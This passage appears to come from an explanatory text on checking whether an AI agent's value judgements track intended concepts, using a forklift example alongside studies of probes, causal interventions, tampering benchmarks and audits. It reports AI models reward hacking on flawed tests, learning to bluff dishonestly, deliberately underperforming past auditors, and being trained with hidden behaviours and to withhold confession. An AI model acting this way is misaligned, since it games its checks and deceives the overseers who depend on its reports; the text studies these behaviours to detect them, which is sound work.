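Sustained hacking began only at about step 164. The share of hacks for which the model showed all three abilities also predicted later hacking. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, those with a high share reached a rate of 37% within 20 steps, while those with a low share reached 5%.

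The representation remained after the hacking had mostly stopped. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the share of hacks the model could fully explain stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Removing the three directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy, but it also caused more ordinary failures, so they don't recommend it as a remedy.

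The questions mention a limited evaluator, so they show what the model can work out when prompted, which may be more than it considers while writing code. The abilities could also serve honest purposes, since a programmer has to understand weak tests to improve them. Among the models compared, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest share, at 0.82, but it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

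Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, also found that a model can keep a truthful representation while its answers become dishonest. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model earned a reward $b$ for claiming without proof that the statement follows, and $r$ for showing that it doesn't. If its attempts to show this succeed with probability $p$, honesty earns more reward on average when $pr > b$. One starting model had $p = 0.77$, so $r$ had to be at least 1.3 times $b$. Below this threshold, the model learned to bluff in most runs. When it stopped answering honestly on the easier version of the task, a linear probe fitted before training could still read the correct answer.

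This agrees with Fel and colleagues' results, because the reward never used the probe and no gradient flowed through it. An agent rewarded only for fast deliveries might likewise keep an accurate representation of injury, which a monitor could detect.

### Larger models

Scale could make these problems better or worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues found less undetected deception in larger models, but their detectors could raise too many false alarms to be practical when the training data differed from the data used to build the detectors. In the experiments of Beigi and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly learned to represent the gap and rarely hacked, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to represent it and did hack.

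Fel and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters in their reliance experiments, and at most nine billion in their experiments on cheating and harmful answers. They leave open whether concepts would remain as readable in frontier-scale models and training runs. They also don't claim that drift, erasure and nonlinear encoding are the only possible changes, since a network could spread a concept across several layers or tokens. They didn't train a planner with a separate world model, so their experiments don't show how a forklift agent's representation of injury would change under the same pressure.

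## Testing whether value judgements track the intended concepts

A forklift agent that takes the detour whenever a worker is in aisle 7 may be avoiding injuries, delays or orange vests. To find out which it is avoiding, a designer needs tests for which these explanations predict different results. Each test below can reveal a fault that the earlier ones would miss.

| Test | Fault it can reveal |
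|---|---|
| Try the harm readout in new settings, and train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels | The probe memorised its training examples |
| Compare scenes that differ only in who is hurt, or in whether the injury is real | The readout detects things that usually accompany harm |
| Change only the predicted injury inside the network | The value function doesn't use the concept |
| Change only irrelevant features | The value function also responds to something else |
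| Search for high-scoring plans and have independent judges examine them | The score fails on plans unlike those in the other tests |

### New settings and meaningless labels

A designer with footage from five warehouses should train the readout on four and test it on the fifth. If she held out random frames from all five instead, the readout could pass by recognising a particular rack or camera angle.

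A good score may reflect what the probe learned from its labels rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang raised this concern in 2019 and proposed control tasks to measure it. In the warehouse, the designer could assign each worker an arbitrary label, A or B, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the network was not trained on these labels, the probe can succeed only by memorising which worker has which. If this control probe is 90% accurate on new frames of the same workers, a score of 95% for injury on those workers is weak evidence that the network represents injury. The same score would be much stronger evidence if the control probe were only 55% accurate.

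Another option is to withhold the correct answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems with rewards assigned at random, so the rewards couldn't teach the models which answers were right. One version of OLMo 2 went from 13.5% to 80% accuracy in its best run. An earlier version, trained on the same responses with the same rewards, never exceeded 9.5%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had an ability it wasn't using. But the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points, and identifying the best run requires the correct answers. The method also measures what a model can learn to do, so it can't show whether a value function uses a concept.

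### Scenes that differ in one fact

A readout can work in every warehouse and still detect the wrong thing. Minimal pairs, which differ in a single fact, can reveal this. One kind of pair swaps roles, so that a forklift hits a worker in one case and a worker hits a forklift in the other. The designer should include passive sentences, or footage from different angles, so that the readout can't pass by using word order or position. She should also include people and machines that are new to the readout, as the test of role binding in the verbalizable workspace showed.

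Another kind of pair separates an injury from its appearance.

| Worker | Camera image | Correct readout | Readout that tracks the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurt | Unhurt worker | 0 | 0 |
| Injured | Injured worker | 1 | 1 |
| Injured | Photograph of an unhurt worker | 1 | 0 |
| Unhurt | Safety film of an injury | 0 | 1 |

Almost all the cases in ordinary footage are those in the top two rows, where both readouts give the same answers. The designer should count a pair as passed only if the readout is right about both scenes. A readout that ignores the difference between the two scenes gets half of the scenes right but passes none of the pairs.

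### Benchmarks with tampered measurements

Cases in which every camera is wrong are hard to stage, so researchers have built datasets that imitate them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns Christiano and colleagues' vault example into short Python programs. A list contains a diamond, and a robber and a protector each run code that can change the list. Three measurements then check the list's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, the diamond is gone but all three measurements indicate it is there, for example because a hard rock has replaced it and other code has altered the remaining two checks.

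The training data has two parts. In the trusted part, the measurements are always correct. In the untrusted part, 40% of the programs are real positives and 10% are fake ones, but nothing marks which are which. A detector has to give real positives higher scores than fake ones.

One method uses cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that something interfered with at least one. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise these cases, then applied it to programs for which all three measurements were positive. They tested this and several other methods on four datasets.

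| Dataset | What the detector has to determine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python vaults | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether the company really makes the profit | The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Instructions for rewriting a text | Whether the text meets a given condition | The tampering probe beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on true labels |
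| Short programs with tests | Whether the program is correct | The simple baselines did better than the probes |

On the stories, probes trained only on trusted examples tended to rank fake positives above real ones. A planner using such a probe would prefer plans that deceive the auditor. The vault result is hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself on how close the four methods came to a detector trained on true labels.

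These experiments used models with 0.35 to 7 billion parameters, and the tampering came from templates and prompts rather than from an AI that had learned to tamper. The experiments still show that a method can work on one kind of tampering and fail on another, so a forklift's designer would need to test any method on several kinds.

### Swapping a concept between two runs

A readout that passes all these tests may still have no effect on the planner. To check, the designer can run the network on two inputs, copy only the predicted injury from one run into the other, and see whether the value changes as it should. Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

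Suppose a plan's value depends on whether it injures the worker ($I$ is 1 or 0) and on how long it takes ($T$, in tens of seconds):

$$V = -10T - 1{,}000\,I.$$

This formula is a hypothesis about the network. The network stores two numbers, $h = (I+T,\; I-T)$, and computes the value as $-505h_1 - 495h_2$, which gives the same result. For aisle 7 with a worker in it, $I = 1$ and $T = 4$, so the activation is $(5, -3)$ and the value is −1,040. For the detour, the activation is $(7, -7)$ and the value is −70.

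Now take aisle 7 as the base run and copy the injury variable from the detour. The hypothesis predicts a plan that takes 40 seconds and injures nobody, with a value of −40. Copying the first number gives $(7, -3)$ and a value of −2,050. Copying the second gives $(5, -7)$ and a value of 940. Both are wrong, because each number mixes injury with time. The designer has to copy along a direction instead:

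$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + u\,\big(u \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

With $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the result is $(4, -4)$, and the value is −40, as predicted.

Researchers can learn this direction with distributed alignment search. In two dimensions, they only need to find its angle. They start from an arbitrary angle, perform the swap, compare the network's output with the prediction and adjust the angle by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights fixed. Here an angle of 0° gives −2,050, 30° gives about −857 and 45° gives the predicted −40. One pair of runs isn't enough, because an angle of about 116° also gives −40. A second pair, in which the source is aisle 7 with nobody in it, rules out that angle because it gives −937 where the hypothesis predicts −40. In a real network, the method learns a rotation of the whole activation space, and researchers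 report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps that produce the predicted result.

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state its main condition as

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

$L$ is the network, and $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$. $H$ is the simpler model, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on it. The map $\tau$ translates the network's state into the simpler model's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then making the matching intervention on the simpler model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) emphasises a stricter version of this condition, in which each concept has a separate block of coordinates.

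A block can contain several neurons. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network checks whether two inputs are equal. Two of its neurons have the same value exactly when the inputs match, so together they hold the answer, though neither holds it alone.

### Swaps that work through an unrelated pathway

A swap can have the predicted effect even if the network never uses the concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if a worker is present and −1 if not, and no later layer uses it. The second is the expected delay in minutes, and the value is −100 times the delay. An empty aisle gives $(-1, 0)$, and a worker who causes no delay gives $(1, 0)$. Both have a value of zero because the agent's value depends only on the delay, not on whether a worker is present.

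If the designer copies from the second run into the first along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, she gets $(0, 1)$, which has a value of −100. This swap uses the difference in the first number to change the second, so the presence of a worker wrongly appears to lower the value.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found such combinations in language models. They prove that if one direction separates two groups of inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output, some invertible linear map links the two, even when they are unrelated in the network. Grant used maps of this kind to transfer counts between networks. In their clearest test, Sutter and colleagues trained a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject determine whether Pythia-1B preferred a singular or plural verb, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent model follows this rule,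 yet the swaps worked. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Rotations alone had weaker effects, though the paper proves that they can also link unrelated directions when stricter conditions hold.

In another test, Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers. A swap along two directions could make it answer as if it had not carried a one, so that 27 plus 64 came to 81. When Sutter and colleagues removed those two directions, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needs these directions for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

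Researchers disagree about which swaps are misleading. In 2024, Makelov and co-authors argued that a swap creates an illusion when it combines one direction that has no effect on the output with another that is normally inactive. Wu and co-authors replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues instead ask whether the combined directions are related in normal operation, though they admit that this is hard to define precisely.

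As a precaution, the forklift's designer can remove the direction she found and check that the value stops responding to workers in ordinary runs. She can also compare unmodified runs with and without a worker who causes no delay, which would have immediately revealed the problem with the agent in the example.

### Maps that fit any network

Some networks may encode injury along a curve or in another form that no rotation can isolate. Researchers can use a more flexible map to look for such encodings, but a sufficiently flexible map makes the test meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that the network solves the task, that every layer keeps all inputs distinct and can lead to every output,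 and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

The result is less surprising given that a map can recover the whole input from any layer that keeps all inputs distinct. The map can then carry out the algorithm's computation itself and produce an activation that leads to the right output.

This also happens in practice, for example in a task where a language model reads that two people found something and one gave it to the other, and has to name the recipient. With a flexible map, the swaps matched the algorithm in 100% of cases on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

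One reply is to require an alignment to work on new kinds of input. The flexible map failed on test sentences containing names that weren't in the training sentences, so it had partly memorised the names. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation should help decide which maps count as explanations. Another reply is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that the network encodes the concept linearly, and parasite features show that linear maps can also mislead. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each concept a separate set of variables, penalising maps that leave out real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It acknowledges that contrived maps could still pass.

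For the forklift, the designer should choose the type of map before seeing any results, then test it on a new warehouse and on a copy of the network with random weights. If the alignment works equally well on the random copy, it provides no evidence about the trained agent.

### Changes that should make no difference

A value function can respond correctly to injury and also respond to vests. A successful swap would not reveal the response to vests because it changes only injury, so the designer also has to change other features and check that the value stays the same.

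Suppose a route with a 1% risk of injury should lose 100 points. If replacing a person's orange vest with a grey jacket raises the score by 60 points, the agent underestimates the danger to anyone in a grey jacket. The designer can repeat the test inside the network by swapping the vest's representation for the jacket's and leaving the injury variable unchanged. The reliance measures described earlier provide a similar test for small changes.

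She first has to decide what is irrelevant. Dim light doesn't make an injury less serious, but it can make one more likely if the forklift's cameras work badly in the dark. The value should then change by exactly as much as the risk does. To separate the two effects, she can hold the predicted injury fixed inside the network while she dims the lights. Any change in the value that remains is an irrelevant response to the light.

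### Searching for plans that fool the score

All of these tests use scenes that people chose. A planner selects its own scenes and favours those whose scores are too high, as in the earlier example with 1,000 routes.

The designer can use a simulator that records every collision to test whether the planner favours harmful plans that the harm readout misses. She runs the planner as usual, collects its highest-scoring plans and gives them to judges who don't use the harm readout, such as people with access to the collision records. She then repeats the test, letting the planner compare ten times as many plans. If the share of harmful plans rises, the planner is finding mistakes in the score, and a more powerful planner will probably find more.

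The judges need information that the plan can't manipulate, so the predicted video alone is not enough. Even with the collision records, the judges will miss any hazard that the simulator omits, such as a cracked rack that collapses a year later.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

Suppose the judges examine 3,000 plans and find no harmful ones. If each plan independently has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The largest $p$ for which the chance is still at least 5% is

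$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

If a system passes about 3,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a forklift that meets 100 people a day could still injure someone every ten days on average. The bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

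The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 plans come from 30 warehouse layouts, and whether the agent fails depends only on the layout, there are only 30 independent tests. The upper bound on the share of layouts that cause failures is then 9.5%.

The bound also assumes that future cases resemble the tests. Suppose the designer tested random routes, and 0.1% of all routes are harmful but wrongly get the top score. A planner that compares 1,000 random routes for each delivery will find at least one of these on about 63% of deliveries, and will choose one. So a 0.1% bound on failures among random routes doesn't apply to the routes the planner chooses.

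Testing the plans that the planner actually chooses solves this problem for its choices in similar warehouses, until someone retrains the agent or lets it search longer. Mistakes by the judges also weaken the bound. If they miss a fifth of harmful plans at random, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If they miss exactly the harmful plans that the search favours, no number of plans judged harmless can establish a bound.

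### Audits of models with planted behaviours

A designer can test only for faults she has thought of. Researchers measure how well auditors find unexpected faults by planting one in a model without telling the auditors what it is. In a 2025 study by Marks and co-authors, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. In a 2025 study by Taylor and co-authors, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

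Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who summarise both studies in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 target models and used an AI agent as the auditor. Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some targets learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing it. All were also trained not to confess.

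The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each target and set of tools.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
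| A second model writes many openings that the target's replies must start with | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best prompting tools. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. These results were partly due to how the auditor used the tools. When a target cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

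Audit success depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A more capable auditor would probably do better, but real faults could be harder to find than the ones tested here, because brief training on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations.

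An operator could use the same approach to check the tests for the forklift. She could ask another team to train several copies of the agent, each with a different secret fault, such as ignoring anyone who is lying down. If her tests found the fault in only half the copies, a clean result for the real agent would be weak evidence that it had no such fault.
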